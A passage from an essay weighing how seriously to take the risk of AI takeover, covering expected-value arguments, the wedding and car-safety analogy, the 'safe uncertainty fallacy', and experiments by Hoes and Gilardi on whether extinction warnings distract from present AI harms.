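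Governments have a further reason to act on modest chances. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. A government that pays for 1,000 separate precautions, each with a 1% chance of preventing a disaster, can expect about ten to succeed. The argument is weaker for a person choosing a career, who gets only a few attempts.

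The calculation changes if the work can backfire. If the programme had a 1% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.8% chance of causing it, perhaps by speeding up dangerous research, the net benefit would fall by four-fifths. People who work on AI safety do accuse one another of running projects that increase the danger. The chance of backfiring seems to me a better reason to hesitate than the risk being small, so each project needs a close look.

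The figures in the table count only people alive today. Some writers also count the septillions who might live in the future, which makes even a minute reduction in risk outweigh everything else. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is a serious objection to that argument, because nobody knows whether so many people will ever exist, and a high risk of extinction makes it less likely. The case for the government's programme doesn't depend on counting these future people.

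### Weddings and car safety

People shouldn't spend all their money on preventing a danger, even one that would ruin everything. In his exchange with Greg Colbourn about AI takeover and dolphins, Fin Moorhouse observed that a car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, but the couple still shouldn't spend nearly the whole wedding budget on car safety.

Colbourn called this a stupid analogy, because car crashes are unlikely. He suggested instead a couple with one partner about to leave on a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list consider a death trap. That couple, he argued, should spend their whole budget on stopping the launch. Moorhouse replied that he hadn't meant to liken the two risks, only to show that a danger can undermine everything else without deserving every resource.

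Moorhouse also worked out how far a disagreement about probability should change priorities. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another at 1%, and they agree about everything else, including how much good an hour's work does on each problem. Work on preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Work on other problems matters only if there is no takeover, so its importance to the first person is

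40% ÷ 99% ≈ 0.4

times what it is to the second. The worried person should care far more about takeover, but loses only about three-fifths of their reason to work on anything else.

The calculation assumes that the other work remains useful if people avoid a takeover. Colbourn disagrees because he thinks the only way to avoid one is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, the other work loses nearly all its value, since plans for living with superintelligence would be pointless if it were never built. At a 1% risk, though, the wedding comparison fits well, and the couple should wear seat belts, choose a sober driver and continue arranging the flowers.

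### When nobody knows what will happen

Some people would set the risk aside because they think the future of AI is too uncertain for any probability to mean much. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander called this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

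Uncertainty alone can't support that conclusion. If someone finds an unlabelled bottle in a garage, not knowing what is in it is a reason not to drink from it. Cowen's mention of the printing press gives some reason for optimism, but only by treating past inventions as a guide to AI, which means the future isn't completely unpredictable.

Price argues that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed estimates, and that doing nothing is one of their options. Someone who puts the chance of takeover anywhere from 0.1% to 20% has a very imprecise estimate, but even 0.1% is high enough to justify some precautions. Brennan adds that companies once used doubts about the ozone hole as a reason to keep selling CFCs. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in 1987, while scientists were still working out what was causing the hole.

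How likely a danger must be before we act on it depends on how much harm a missed danger would do compared with a false alarm. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out not to be real, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, so the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the danger. That seems right for measures with few drawbacks, such as testing and containment. It is less clear for a long halt to AI development, since a false alarm could delay medicines that would have saved many lives.

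### Does the worry crowd out present harms?

A remaining reason to set takeover aside is that discussing it distracts people from harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. This could be a good reason even if the risk of takeover were fairly high, provided the distraction was large and the discussion did little to reduce the risk.

Swoboda and colleagues find this objection largely unsupported. Technology executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives have also had a lot of influence over policy, and they usually gained it while playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is always a fixed quantity, since rules for today's systems may help with later ones. They do accept that some choices compete. For example, removing bias from training data helps with a present harm but might do nothing to prevent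 a takeover.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content.

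The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
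| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). It is the only result that looks like distraction, but it didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

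This is good evidence that reading an alarming headline doesn't make people stop caring about biased algorithms. It is little evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, or about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the effects on funding, regulation and whose expertise counts are still unknown. Parliamentary committees find it harder than individuals to attend to two issues at once, because their hearing time is limited. Researchers could test whether institutions are distracted by comparing how much time and money legislatures and research funders gave to present harms before and after the warnings about extinction became prominent in 2023.
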